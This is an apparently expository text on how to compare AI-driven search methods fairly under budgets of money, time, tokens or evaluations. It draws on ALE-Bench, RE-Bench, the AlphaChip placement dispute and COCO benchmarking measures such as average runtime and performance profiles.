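Imajuku and colleagues let four models refine their solutions for four hours. The costs for three of them imply roughly 260 responses per problem for GPT-4.1 mini, 150 for o4-mini-high and 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then tested their own system, ALE-Agent, on ten of the problems with the same four-hour limit. All the rows below use Gemini 2.5 Pro.

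| System | Average performance | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential refinement | 1,198 | $11.10 |
| ALE-Agent, basic version | 1,167 | $7.64 |
| With advice on standard techniques | 1,264 | $11.12 |
| With advice and a wide parallel search | 1,879 | $100.33 |

The parallel search added 615 points, which is a lot on this scale, but it cost nine times as much. Since the price per response hardly changed, the agent must have produced about eleven times as many responses. The better score could come from the way the search chooses which programs to extend or from the additional candidates. Telling these explanations apart would require giving a simpler method the same $100, for instance by drawing about 900 independent samples in the same four hours.

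Systems given the same time limit may also use different amounts of it. OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, had the same four hours but often stopped early. With o4-mini-high, it spent $2.26 per problem and averaged a score of 859, while plain refinement with the same model spent $7.22 and averaged 1,411. An engineer may fairly count stopping early as a flaw in OpenHands, but the scores don't show how well it would have done if it had spent as much as plain refinement.

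### People and AI systems against the clock

Time is the obvious unit for comparing AI systems with people, because people don't use tokens. In 2024 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published *RE-Bench*, a set of seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning engineering. It compared AI agents with 61 human experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The leader depended on the time limit:

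| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

A time budget could be split across several attempts, with only the best one counted, so 32 hours for the experts meant the best of four eight-hour attempts. The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts and at much lower cost. They took the lead early and then improved slowly, while the experts made better use of additional hours. An equal dollar limit would have given the agents far more hours than the experts, and an equal limit on the number of solutions tested would have favored the experts. The models date from 2024, so the time budgets at which the experts overtook the agents shouldn't be read as estimates for current systems.

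*ALE-Bench* found a similar pattern a year later. The full version of ALE-Agent averaged 2,285 on problems from short contests, where humans usually have about four hours, and 1,474 on problems from contests that last one to two weeks. Imajuku and colleagues suggest that AI systems do well in short contests partly because they generate so many programs, and that the more sophisticated solutions people devise in long contests are harder to match. ALE-Agent generated about a thousand programs per problem, which no human could do even in two weeks.

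That explanation is plausible, but the time limits differ as well. ALE-Agent had four hours on every problem, including those where human entrants had 200 hours or more. Some of its weakness on long contests may come from stopping so early. On short contests, the comparison with humans is fairer in hours, but not in the number of programs tried.

AI systems have also entered live contests, where all entrants have the same time limit. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that ALE-Agent placed 21st among more than 1,000 human entrants in May 2025. The agent later won another of these contests against 804 people. Sakana AI says it used $1,300 of computing, thirteen times what the benchmark version spent per problem. The winning version also used several frontier models, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from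 the extra spending. The equivalent cost for the human entrants would be mostly their labor.

Disclosing a dollar figure helps, but not every developer does it. At AtCoder's 2025 world finals, an OpenAI model came second after working autonomously for ten hours under the same rules as the human finalists, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* reports that the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won narrowly. OpenAI, which sponsored the event, didn't reveal which model it used, so outsiders can't estimate the cost from public prices.

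The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) required at least five minutes between submissions and allowed none overnight. Such rules limit how often an AI system can submit to the official judge, but they don't limit its total search, because AtCoder's heuristic contests supply tools for generating test cases and scoring programs locally. An entrant with a large cluster could test thousands of programs between two submissions.

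### Choosing a main unit and a second one

The main unit of budget should measure the resource that runs out first for the people who will use the result. If they have a fixed sum and pay a provider for each call, the unit is dollars. If every candidate needs a day in a laboratory, the unit is evaluations, and the price of the model hardly matters.

The second unit should be the one in which the methods differ most once the main unit is equal. In the imaginary comparison, at the original prices and equal dollars, the three methods differ about 25-fold in elapsed time and only about sixfold in evaluations. Elapsed time is then the more useful figure to print beside the cost. These pairs fit the common cases:

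| Situation | Main unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring costs much more than proposing | Evaluations | Dollars |
| Scoring is cheap and a paid model writes the candidates | Dollars, with the date of the prices | Elapsed time |
| The methods share a model and differ only in the search rule | Tokens, with input and output separate | Evaluations |
| The team runs its own models and evaluator | GPU hours, with the type of chip | Elapsed time |
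| There is a deadline, or human opponents | Elapsed time | Dollars |

Researchers should fix both units before the first run, because afterwards they may be tempted to pick the one that ranks their own method first. Logging the raw quantities for each call, including the model version, input and output token counts, and start and end times, lets others convert the budget later. If the two units rank the methods differently, the reported result should include both comparisons, for example "ten times faster at twice the price".

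## Counting what was spent before the search began

A $20 budget per problem normally covers only the costs from a method's first model call onwards. Before that call, somebody may have trained a model for days, tried dozens of settings or put an expert's knowledge into the prompt. The budget excludes this work, even though it can affect the score more than the choice of search method.

Compute used before the search can in principle be added to the budget. Expert knowledge has no obvious equivalent in compute, so the practical solution is to give every method the same help. This isn't possible when the comparison uses a closed system's published scores, so readers have to rely on what its developers disclose.

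### Hints in the prompt

ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for packing 26 circles includes the best-known value and suggests using circles of different sizes, with larger ones in the middle and smaller ones at the edges. It also lists numerical optimizers that can set the radii once the centers are fixed.

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this expert prompt and three times with a minimal one, which states the task and includes code that checks whether a packing is valid. They kept all other settings the same, including the starting program. ShinkaEvolve reached its published score in all three runs with the expert prompt and in one of the three with the minimal prompt.

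Three runs per prompt is very few. If the prompts made no difference and four of the six runs happened to succeed, there would be a one in five chance that all three expert-prompt runs were among them. So we can't use this experiment to estimate how much the hints helped, but it is still a good reason to distrust a comparison in which only one system had them.

An expert prompt may also contain the results of earlier searches. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers ran the system, looked at its mistakes and added instructions to prevent them. If so, those earlier runs contributed to the record but are not counted in the 150 samples reported for it.

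Giving every method the same prompt may not make the comparison fair, because a prompt written for one method may not suit another. When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt to two simpler methods, both scored slightly lower than with the minimal prompt, so sharing the expert prompt could still favor ShinkaEvolve. Giving every method a minimal prompt is safer, and a team that wants to measure how much the hints help can run each method with each prompt. Papers should print the full prompt and explain how the team arrived at it, including any changes during the search.

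### The starting program

A good starting program also gives a search a head start. If another optimizer started from the program that OpenEvolve had reached after ten generations, it would skip that part of the search, but its evaluation count would still begin at zero.

The starting score can understate how much a program helps the search, because a program with a poor score can contain useful tools. By default, ShinkaEvolve comes with a function that estimates how large the circles can be for given centers. In an early version of their work, Gideoni and colleagues put an exact version of this function into the prompt for independent sampling, which then matched ShinkaEvolve's packing score with 1,000 samples. A search without such a function has to use part of its budget to find one.

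Researchers can equalize the starting point by giving every method the same crude program. If they can't, they should publish each starting program and plot its score as the first point of the anytime curve. If a starting program came from an earlier search, that search should count toward the budget.

### Reformulating the problem

Before a search can start, somebody has to decide what form a solution may take. The uncertainty inequality, one of the problems in AlphaEvolve's collection, shows how much this choice can matter. It concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each has a distance from zero beyond which it is never negative. The goal is to find how small the product of these two distances can be, given some conditions on the function. Any valid function gives an upper bound on the answer, so a lower score is better.

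The usual approach is to write the function as a weighted sum of fixed pieces based on Hermite polynomials and search for the best weights. Mathematicians had reached 0.3523 with four pieces. AlphaEvolve kept this formulation and reached 0.3521. ShinkaEvolve and two simple baselines also reached 0.3521 when Gideoni and colleagues gave each a budget of $20.

Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight pieces instead of four, and rescaled the polynomials because the higher ones had caused numerical errors. With the same $20, all three methods reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound by about 0.0039, more than ten times the AI searches' gain with the old one. This makes sense because the new formulation allowed every function the old one did, and many more.

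The three methods tied under both formulations, so this problem doesn't show which is best. But if only one had been given the new formulation, it would have looked clearly better than the other two with the same search budget. Luck is also unlikely to explain the improvement, unlike in the prompt experiment, because all three methods improved.

A fair comparison needs the same problem formulation and evaluator for all methods. A team announcing a discovery should say who devised the formulation and what earlier versions it replaced. If an AI system reformulates the problem during the run, the search budget already includes that work, and the system deserves credit for it.

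### Tuning and unreported runs

Suppose a team tries 30 combinations of settings at $20 each, picks the best one and reports a final run that cost another $20. The team has spent $620. If it tuned the settings on the same problem, the 30 earlier runs were also searches for that problem's solution, and all $620 belongs in the budget. If it tuned them on other problems and then kept them fixed, the $600 is a one-off cost that can be spread over every later use of the settings.

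Developers have an incentive to tune their own method carefully and run its rivals with default settings. Gideoni and colleagues did roughly the opposite. ShinkaEvolve wasn't competitive with their simple baselines at its default settings, so they adjusted it. The most important change was to limit the model's reasoning to 1,024 tokens per reply, which allowed many more generations for $20. They didn't tune the baselines thoroughly, which makes the baselines' good results more convincing than if the tuning had favored them.

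It is fairer to give each method the same tuning budget and to tune on problems that are not used in the final comparison. The paper should then list the settings tried for every method compared.

Abandoned runs are harder to detect. A team might stop one run because a server crashed and another because its scores looked poor. Leaving the crashed run out of the average score does little harm if the crash had nothing to do with the scores, although the budget it used still counts. Leaving out the poor run selects for luck, as does reporting the best of several runs without saying how many there were. The team can prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance and publishing a log of every run it starts, with the budget it used and the reason it ended. Without such a log, readers should treat the stated budget as a minimum.

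### The dispute over chip placement

Researchers have argued for years over the uncounted work that came before the search in a Google system that designs chip layouts. Before arranging a chip's many small cells, engineers have to place its larger components, called macros, which are often memory blocks. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google presented a reinforcement learning method, in which a program learns from the scores of its own attempts. The program places the macros one at a time on a grid, and a second program places the small cells in clusters. A formula called the proxy cost then combines wire length, density and congestion into a single score, and lower is better.

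The paper said that the method took under six hours to produce layouts at least comparable to those of human designers. Google later named the method AlphaChip and used its layouts in several generations of the company's AI chips.

*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) compared the open-source version of Google's reinforcement learning method with several other methods. One was simulated annealing, a classical method that makes random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse one, but less often as the search goes on. Each annealing run used 320 parallel workers for 12.5 hours and kept the best layout. Annealing had the lower proxy cost on four of the six test designs and shorter wires on five. Google's method did better on four designs in total negative slack, which measures how far a chip's signals miss their timing targets.

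In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) combined these results with an unpublished evaluation from inside Google. He concluded that Google's method was worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software, and was also slower. He published a version in a computing magazine in November 2024 as *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the 2023 reassessment hadn't tested their method as published. They listed these differences:

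| | *Nature* paper | 2023 reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 48 hours on 20 chip blocks | None |
| Programs collecting experience for the learner | 512 | 26 |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 |
| Chip technology | Below 7 nanometers | 45 and 12 nanometers |

They added that Cheng and colleagues had stopped training too early on the four designs whose full training curves were published. They also said that Markov had co-written the unpublished evaluation without disclosing it, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. They had a stake too, as inventors of the method.

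### What each side counted

The six hours in the *Nature* paper cover a pretrained model's work on a new chip block and leave out the 48 hours it spent training on other blocks. On Ariane, an open-source processor design, Goldie and colleagues report that an untrained model took 48 hours to approach the results a pretrained one could produce in six.

AlphaChip's developers call the ability to learn from earlier chips the method's key advantage, and they compare the 2023 test to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go. The objection is fair if the question is how well AlphaChip can perform. But if pretraining is part of the method, the computation it used should count toward AlphaChip's budget in any comparison with simulated annealing, which had no pretraining.

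Cheng and colleagues trained from scratch on every design, so they left out both the compute used in pretraining and the benefit of pretraining. Therefore, neither the six-hour figure nor the 2023 comparison accounts for all the compute used by the method that Google recommends.

### A new test with the pretrained model

Cheng and colleagues answered most of these objections in an updated assessment, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025. They started from a model that Google had pretrained on 20 blocks of its own chips and released in August 2024. They used 256 experience collectors, doubled the number of training iterations and added designs in 7-nanometer technology. They still used eight GPUs, citing an earlier paper in which Google researchers got their best results with that number. They also improved the simulated annealing program.

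On nine combinations of design and technology, annealing had the lower proxy cost in six and the shorter wires in seven. The pretrained AlphaChip had better total negative slack in six. The team also tested both methods on a version of Ariane that Google had published itself, and on copies enlarged two and four times:

| Macros | Proxy cost, AlphaChip | Proxy cost, annealing | CPU thread-hours, AlphaChip | CPU thread-hours, annealing |
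|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 0.761 | 0.750 | 31,800 | 890 |
| 266 | 0.735 | 0.729 | 49,800 | 550 |
| 532 | 0.707 | 0.693 | 108,700 | 800 |

Thread-hours here are the running time multiplied by the number of processor threads, which was 576 for AlphaChip and 80 for annealing. AlphaChip also used eight GPUs throughout, and the figures exclude its pretraining. Annealing scored slightly better with between 1/136 and 1/36 of the thread-hours.

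Its lead in score is small enough that chance might explain some of it, but the difference in computing is far too large to be noise. In a separate test on another version of Ariane, each method's proxy cost had a standard deviation of about 0.01 between runs. Annealing averaged 0.926 over ten runs and AlphaChip 0.949 over nine, a clear difference, but the team had trained AlphaChip from scratch for this test.

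The new results support one important point made by Goldie and colleagues, that leaving out pretraining had put their method at a disadvantage. On two larger designs in 12-nanometer technology, the pretrained model's proxy cost was 12% and 15% lower than that of a model trained from scratch. On one of these, MemPool Group, pretraining changed the winner. Annealing (0.956) beat the model trained from scratch (1.107) but lost to the pretrained model (0.943). On the 532-macro version of Ariane, training from scratch failed altogether.

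The evidence for faster learning is weaker. When Cheng and colleagues trained on Ariane in three technologies, a model starting from scratch took about as long as the pretrained ones to reach a good layout. They couldn't reproduce the large speedup Google had reported.

The 2025 results also show that missing pretraining and too few experience collectors can't fully explain why annealing did well in 2023. With both corrected, annealing still had the lower proxy cost on most designs and used much less computing. Markov's claim that annealing beats AlphaChip is fairly well supported for proxy cost and wire length, but the timing results favor AlphaChip.

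It remains unclear which method produces better chips. Cheng and colleagues found that proxy cost predicts the quality of the finished design poorly, so a better score on it may not mean a better chip. AlphaChip might also do better on Google's own chips, which resemble the ones it was trained on. Goldie and colleagues point to its use in production and to a blind internal study in which it beat two commercial tools, but outsiders can't check either comparison. Communications of the ACM asked Google and DeepMind for benchmarks of AlphaChip's performance and didn't get them. Use in real chips is good evidence that the layouts are useful, but it doesn't show what another method could have done with the same resources.

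The thread-hours also leave out some of the resources spent on each method. They omit the effort Cheng and colleagues put into improving the annealing program, and they omit AlphaChip's failed runs. The team found that two AlphaChip runs with the same design, settings and machine could end differently, one settling on a good layout and the other failing to learn. They therefore had to repeat failed runs before concluding that the method couldn't handle a design. An engineer using AlphaChip would also have to spend computing time on failed runs.

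### Spreading a one-off cost over many problems

Whether pretraining is worth its cost depends on how often the trained model will be used. Dividing a one-off cost among the problems that benefit from it is called amortization. If training costs F dollars, each later run costs c dollars and the model works on N problems, the cost per problem is

F/N + c

Suppose one method costs $10,000 to train and then solves each problem for $5, while another needs no training and reaches the same score for $50 per problem.

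| Number of problems | Training cost per problem | Total per problem, trained method | Total per problem, untrained method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $10,005 | $50 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $1,005 | $50 |
| 1,000 | $10 | $15 | $50 |

The trained method becomes cheaper at the 223rd problem. A paper that reported only the $5 would make it look ten times cheaper than the other method in every row of the table.

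The same calculation gives the budget for a fair comparison of scores. If the trained method will be used on ten problems, the untrained one should get $1,005 for each, about twenty times what it needed to reach the original score. With that much more search, it might find something better. For a thousand problems, the fair budget falls to $15 per problem, and the untrained method probably won't reach the original score.

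With the times that Goldie and colleagues report, the formula gives a lower total for pretraining from the second block onward, assuming that the hardware is the same throughout and every block behaves like Ariane. One block takes 54 hours with pretraining (48 hours of pretraining and six hours of work on the block) and 48 hours from scratch. Two blocks take 60 hours with pretraining and 96 hours from scratch.

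In the 2025 tests on Ariane, each AlphaChip run used at least 35 times as much processor time as simulated annealing, before counting any pretraining. Spreading the pretraining over more chips can reduce its share to almost nothing, but it doesn't reduce the processor time each run needs. AlphaChip would have to produce better layouts, for example ones with better timing, to justify the extra processor time.

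Choosing N leaves room for wishful thinking, because a developer can always assume a million future users. It is better to report F and c separately, along with the number of problems the trained model has actually been used on, so that readers can put in their own numbers. For an engineer who downloads a free pretrained model, F is zero. A company that has to train its own model spends all of F, and may have to spend it again when its designs change too much for the old model to be useful.

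Language models are an extreme case of amortization. Training one is very expensive, but people then use it for an enormous number of tasks, and providers presumably recover part of the cost through the price of each token. If two search methods use the same model, its training cost doesn't affect the comparison. It does matter when comparing a method that uses a language model with a classical optimizer on total compute, though a customer who pays by the token can reasonably ignore it.

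Separately, the model's training data may have included the best-known solution, and dividing by N does not correct for that. Gideoni and colleagues avoided one form of this problem by using models whose training data ended in January 2025, months before AlphaEvolve's results appeared. When a record is older than the model, the paper should report that, since the search may have started with the answer.

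## Recording whole runs and measuring time to a target

Many papers on AI search report only the final score of each run. Researchers who benchmark classical optimizers log the whole run, so they can use the same log to study any smaller budget and any easier target. Hansen and colleagues built this practice into COCO (Comparing Continuous Optimizers), a free platform for testing programs that minimize a function of real-valued variables. Dozens of researchers have used it to benchmark well over a hundred algorithms.

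Most of COCO's methods carry over to AI search. The main exception is the choice of targets, because COCO's standard test problems have known optima.

### What to log

In COCO, the observer component records each run's progress, so people who write optimizers don't have to write logging code. Moré and Wild (2008), in *Benchmarking Derivative-Free Optimization Algorithms*, describe a simple version that any team can copy. They saved the score of every point an optimizer tried and afterwards computed the best-so-far score at each evaluation. If an optimizer stopped early, they carried its last score forward to the end of the budget.

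For LLM-driven search, the log needs one row per candidate, with its score or the reason it failed, and the token counts and times of the model calls. If the budget allows, the search should continue after it matches the best-known value, because a later comparison may need a harder target.

Before reading results for smaller budgets off the curve of a long run, researchers need to check whether the method's behavior depends on its total budget. *Anytime Benchmarking of Budget-Dependent Algorithms with the COCO Platform* (Tušar, Hansen and Brockhoff, 2017) points out that this is true of some methods, which may, for instance, save their last evaluations for a final refinement. AI agents that can see their remaining balance may do something similar, so the score after $100 of a $300 run isn't necessarily what a $100 run would have reached.

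Their solution is to run the method separately at several increasing budgets and join the pieces into one curve. The first 100 evaluations come from a run with a budget of 100, evaluations 101 to 1,000 from a run with a budget of 1,000, and so on. Budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 add up to 11,100 evaluations, only 11% more than the longest run.

Tušar and colleagues tried this on an evolutionary algorithm that uses a larger population when it has a larger budget. On problems with ten variables, the population was 12 for a budget of 100 evaluations and 48 for a budget of 10,000. The versions with smaller budgets generally improved faster at the start, so a curve from the longest run alone would have understated what the algorithm could do with a small budget.

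### Fixed budget or fixed target

In a *fixed-budget comparison*, we draw a vertical line through the anytime curves at some budget and compare the scores. In a *fixed-target comparison*, we draw a horizontal line at a target score and compare the budgets that the methods needed to reach it.

Suppose one circle-packing method reaches a score of 2.60 after 300 evaluations, when a rival has reached only 2.52. The rival reaches 2.60 after 2,100 evaluations. The horizontal line at 2.60 shows that the first method needed one-seventh as many evaluations to reach this target. The vertical line at 300 evaluations shows a lead of 0.08, which is hard to judge because the first score is 3% higher but also more than three times closer to the 2.634 that OpenEvolve reached.

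Hansen and colleagues prefer fixed targets for this reason. They argue that nobody can know in advance how much harder it is to make a score twice as good, since this depends on the problem and even on the two scores. Needing seven times as many evaluations means the same thing on every problem. That ratio also doesn't depend on the scoring formula. If we rescored both logs with the square of the sum of radii, the 3% lead would become 6%, but the target would become 6.76 and the methods would still reach it after 300 and 2,100 evaluations. The ratio does depend on the target, however, and might be two at a target of 2.50.

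Comparing methods at a fixed budget is more useful to someone with a deadline than measuring time to a target. Moré and Wild say in *Derivative-Free Optimization Solvers* that, in their experience, users with expensive problems want the largest improvement they can get within a given budget. An engineer with $50 to spend has already set the budget at which to compare methods. A method that reaches an excellent score seven times faster doesn't help her if getting there still costs $400.

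If the target is too hard, some runs never reach it and have no runtime to compare. Comparing final scores at a fixed budget can also fail, because good methods end up tied if the budget is too large. Ties are a real risk on the problems AlphaEvolve tackled, since it matched the best-known value on about three quarters of them. Another system that did the same would look equally good on final scores, even if it needed a tenth of the evaluations.

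A team with complete logs can make both comparisons without extra runs. It should report the fixed-budget result first if readers are choosing a tool for a known budget, and the fixed-target result first if it claims that one search method is more efficient.

### Average runtime

Suppose methods A and B get ten runs each, and the experimenter stops any run that hasn't reached the target after 1,000 evaluations. A succeeds in four runs, after 200, 300, 400 and 500 evaluations. B succeeds in eight, after 450, 550, 600, 700, 700, 800, 850 and 950 evaluations, an average of 700.

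If we look only at successful runs, A is twice as fast, with an average of 350 evaluations. If we look only at success rates, B is twice as reliable. The *average runtime*, or aRT, combines speed and reliability. It is the number of evaluations spent before the target was reached, including those in failed runs, divided by the number of successful runs:

- A: (1,400 + 6 × 1,000) / 4 = 1,850
- B: (5,600 + 2 × 1,000) / 8 = 950

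The formula comes from imagining a user who restarts the method until a run succeeds. If each run succeeds with probability p, the user needs 1/p runs on average. The last one succeeds, so the average number of failures is 1/p − 1, or (1 − p)/p. The expected total is therefore

(average length of a successful run) + (1 − p)/p × (average length of a failed run)

For A, p is 0.4, so a user can expect 1.5 failures before the first success. The total is 350 + 1.5 × 1,000 = 1,850, as before. For B it is 700 + 0.25 × 1,000 = 950. If p is the observed share of successes, this expression equals total evaluations divided by the number of successes.

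A's aRT is longer than any of its runs because it includes the restarts. The same calculation works with dollars or tokens instead of time. If every run fails, the aRT is undefined, and the report can only give the amount the runs used.

### The stopping rule is part of the method

A's failed runs account for most of its aRT, and their length was the experimenter's choice. If we take the same twenty runs and stop them earlier, we get very different results:

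| Limit per run | Successes, A | aRT, A | Successes, B | aRT, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 | 1,450 | 0 | Undefined |
| 500 | 4 | 1,100 | 1 | 4,950 |
| 700 | 4 | 1,400 | 5 | 1,300 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1,850 | 8 | 950 |

A seems four and a half times as fast as B with a limit of 500, but B seems almost twice as fast as A with a limit of 1,000. A's good runs finish early, so stopping the others saves time, while B's runs need longer to finish.

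The fairest comparison lets each method use its own stopping rule. If A's developers recommend restarting after 500 evaluations, A's aRT is 1,100, fairly close to B's 950 with a limit of 1,000. But the developers have to choose that limit before the test. Picking the best row of the table afterwards is a form of tuning, and A would probably do somewhat worse in ten new runs with a limit picked that way.

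Hansen and colleagues warn that a limit imposed only for the benchmark can make a method look worse than it is, especially if fewer than half of the runs succeed. They advise keeping the method's own stopping conditions and using any remaining budget for restarts. Independent restarts make success more likely, but they generally don't improve the average runtime (aRT), because the later successes take more evaluations.

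Most LLM-driven evolutionary searches stop after a set number of generations, which is a weak stopping rule. A paper that reports an average runtime (aRT) for such a system should also include a rule for when users should abandon a run, such as after 50 generations without improvement.

### Simulated restarts

An average doesn't show how much the cost varies from one user to the next. A team could measure this by restarting each method until it succeeds, hundreds of times over, but that would be expensive. COCO instead simulates the restarts from runs it already has:

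1. Pick one of the logged runs at random.
2. If it failed, add its full length to the total, put it back and pick again.
3. If it succeeded, add the number of evaluations it took to reach the target, and stop.

Repeating this about a thousand times gives a distribution of simulated runtimes. With each run limited to 1,000 evaluations, one of A's simulated searches might consist of two failed runs and the run that succeeded after 300 evaluations, for a total of 2,300. Of A's simulated searches, 40% finish within 500 evaluations, 64% within 1,500 and 78% within 2,500. A's median is 1,300, well below its average of 1,850, because a few unlucky searches take very long. B's median is 700.

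The restart simulation needs at least one successful run and treats the runs as interchangeable. In COCO, the runs are usually on about 15 versions of the same function, each with its optimum in a different place. In AI search, they would normally be repeated runs on one task. The simulation doesn't describe restarts that reuse programs from the failed run, because those restarts aren't independent.

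### The distribution of runtimes

The *runtime distribution* is the share of searches that have reached the target, plotted against the budget. Statisticians call such a plot an empirical cumulative distribution function, or ECDF. We can compare optimizers on it at a fixed budget or at a fixed share. At a budget of 500 evaluations, A has reached the target in 40% of simulated searches and B in 10%. At a share of 80%, B needs 950 evaluations and A needs 3,200, so B is more than three times as fast for someone who wants an 80% chance of success. On a logarithmic budget axis, the horizontal distance between the two curves shows this factor.

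One target shows only part of what happened in a run, so COCO usually uses many. For functions with a known optimum, it uses 51 by default, ranging from 100 above the optimum down to a hundred-millionth above it. COCO counts each pair of function and target as one problem and plots the share of problems solved within each budget.

For example, given targets of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.6, OpenEvolve's circle-packing search reached two by generation 10, four by generation 100 and all five by the end. For a single run, the distribution is just the anytime curve redrawn as a staircase with one step per target. But it also lets us combine runs from different tasks, because the share of targets reached has the same scale for circle packing and for code speed.

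However, that share depends on the list of targets. If the five targets had all been between 2.5 and 2.63, OpenEvolve would have reached none by generation 100. An author can favor an optimizer that improves early by including many easy targets, or one that improves late by including many hard ones. Authors should therefore fix the targets before the runs, as they should the unit of budget.

A combined curve also doesn't show which problems a method solved. Two methods that each solved half the problems may have solved different halves. Hansen and colleagues never combine problems with different numbers of variables, because a user knows that number in advance and can choose an optimizer accordingly. For the same reason, it makes little sense to combine packing problems with code-optimization problems if users know which kind they have.

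### Performance profiles and data profiles

Researchers often want to compare methods over a set of problems, each with one target. Dolan and Moré explain in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* that averaging the runtimes works badly. The few hardest problems dominate the average, and a problem on which any method failed has to be either dropped, which is unfair to the methods that solved it, or given an arbitrary penalty. Counting the problems on which each method was fastest avoids both difficulties but doesn't show how much faster it was.

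Their *performance profile* divides each method's runtime on a problem by the best runtime of any method on that problem. The fastest method gets a ratio of 1, and one that took three times as long gets a ratio of 3. For each ratio, the profile shows the share of problems on which a method's runtime was within that factor of the best. Its height at a ratio of 1 is the share of problems on which the method was fastest, and it levels off at the share the method solved.

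Dolan and Moré tested four optimization programs on problems in control and parameter estimation. LOQO was the fastest on about 61% of them. MINOS was the best choice for users who wanted to solve 75% of the problems as efficiently as possible. SNOPT was fastest on fewer problems than either but solved over 90%. The best program depended on how a user weighed speed against reliability, which a single ranking would have hidden.

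Performance profiles have two weaknesses for our purpose. A method's curve depends on which other methods are in the comparison, so adding a fast method can change the others' curves without any reruns. A ratio also doesn't show how many evaluations were needed. A method that is ten times slower may have needed ten evaluations instead of one, or 10,000 instead of 1,000.

Moré and Wild introduced the *data profile* for users with a limited budget. It shows the share of problems that a method solves within a given number of evaluations, so it is a runtime distribution with one target per problem. They divide the number of evaluations by the number of variables plus one, because problems with more variables usually need more evaluations. A program written by a language model has no obvious number of variables, so it makes more sense to measure its search budget in plain evaluations or dollars.

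An example based on theirs shows how the two profiles can rank methods differently. Of ten problems, one method solves four, taking 20 evaluations on each, and another solves the other six, taking 50 on each. The second has the higher performance profile at every ratio, 60% against 40%. But a user limited to 30 evaluations per problem should pick the first, because the second will have solved nothing by then, and only the data profile shows this.

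Moré and Wild saw a milder reversal in real data. On a set of functions with sharp kinks, one optimizer solved more problems than another at nearly every budget from 25 to 100 units. But it did worse than the other in the performance profile, which included slightly longer runs.

They also show how to use a data profile for planning. On 53 smooth problems, their three optimizers needed about 20, 35 and 55 units to solve half the problems to a given accuracy. Both kinds of profile are still common, and OptiProfiler, a benchmarking platform from Huang, Ragonneau and Zhang (2026), produces them automatically.

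### Setting targets without a known optimum

COCO normally defines a target as a distance from the optimum. When the optimum is unknown, targets can reasonably come from three other sources.

**The best-known value.** Moré and Wild count a problem as solved when a method has covered a set share of the distance from the starting score to a reference score. For a task where higher is better, the target is

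start + (1 − τ) × (reference − start)

where τ is the share of the distance that may remain. OpenEvolve's packing search started at 1.87. With 2.634 as the reference, the target is 2.558 for a τ of 0.1, 2.626 for 0.01 and 2.6332 for 0.001. Using several values of τ shows whether a method is good at getting close, at finishing, or both. All methods need the same starting score in the formula, even if they begin from different programs.

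Moré and Wild's reference was the best score that any tested method reached within the budget. They argued against using the true optimum even when it is known, because when evaluations are expensive, perhaps no method could get near it. With their choice, at least one method always reaches the target. But if all the tested methods are poor, the reference is poor too, and a method can "solve" every problem without producing anything useful. A published best-known value avoids this, though a record from a huge search may be out of reach for every method with a $20 budget. Using several values of τ helps with that too.

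**Published scores.** Each earlier result can serve as a target. For the uncertainty inequality, where lower is better, the targets could be the mathematicians' 0.3523, AlphaEvolve's 0.3521 and the 0.3482 from the new formulation. They are easy to explain, since reaching one means matching a particular piece of work. But the gaps between them may be very uneven. A decent method might reach the first two at almost the same time and then never reach the third, particularly if it has to use the old formulation. Published scores are also often rounded, so a paper should state exactly what counts as reaching 0.3521.

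COCO also offers *runlength-based targets*, which depend on how far a reference method gets with given budgets. For each budget the experimenter chooses, the target is the easiest score for which the reference method's aRT exceeds that budget.

Suppose the reference method is independent sampling with the same language model, and its log gives these results:

| Score | aRT of independent sampling |
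|---|---|
| 2.30 | 8 |
| 2.40 | 25 |
| 2.50 | 90 |
| 2.55 | 140 |
| 2.60 | 700 |

The targets are 2.40 for a budget of 10 evaluations, 2.50 for 30, 2.55 for 100, and 2.60 for 300. A new method with an aRT of 50 for the 2.55 target would reach it nearly three times as fast as independent sampling.

Hansen and colleagues like this approach because budgets are easier to choose sensibly than scores. For expensive problems, COCO uses 31 such targets, with budgets from 0.5 to 50 evaluations per variable. Its reference is an artificial algorithm that combines the best 2009 workshop results for each function and target. The main disadvantage is that the targets all depend on the reference data. With AI search, the provider may withdraw the reference model, so the team should publish the log as well as the targets. A reference method also can't supply targets beyond its best score, so we still need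 published scores for those.

For most AI tasks, it seems best to use runlength-based targets for the range that a simple method reaches and two or three published scores as targets above that range.

### When the best-known value improves

A new record can change old results without any new experiments. Suppose the reference score for the packing problem rises from 2.634 to 2.636. With a τ of 0.001, the target rises from 2.6332 to 2.6352. A run that ended at 2.634 changes from a success to a failure, so the method's aRT goes up or becomes undefined.

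The simplest way to keep a claim true after the record is beaten is to name the target by its value and date, as in "reached 2.634, the best-known value in May 2025" rather than "reached the best-known value". Benchmark maintainers can then add the new record as another target and keep the old ones, so that earlier results remain comparable.

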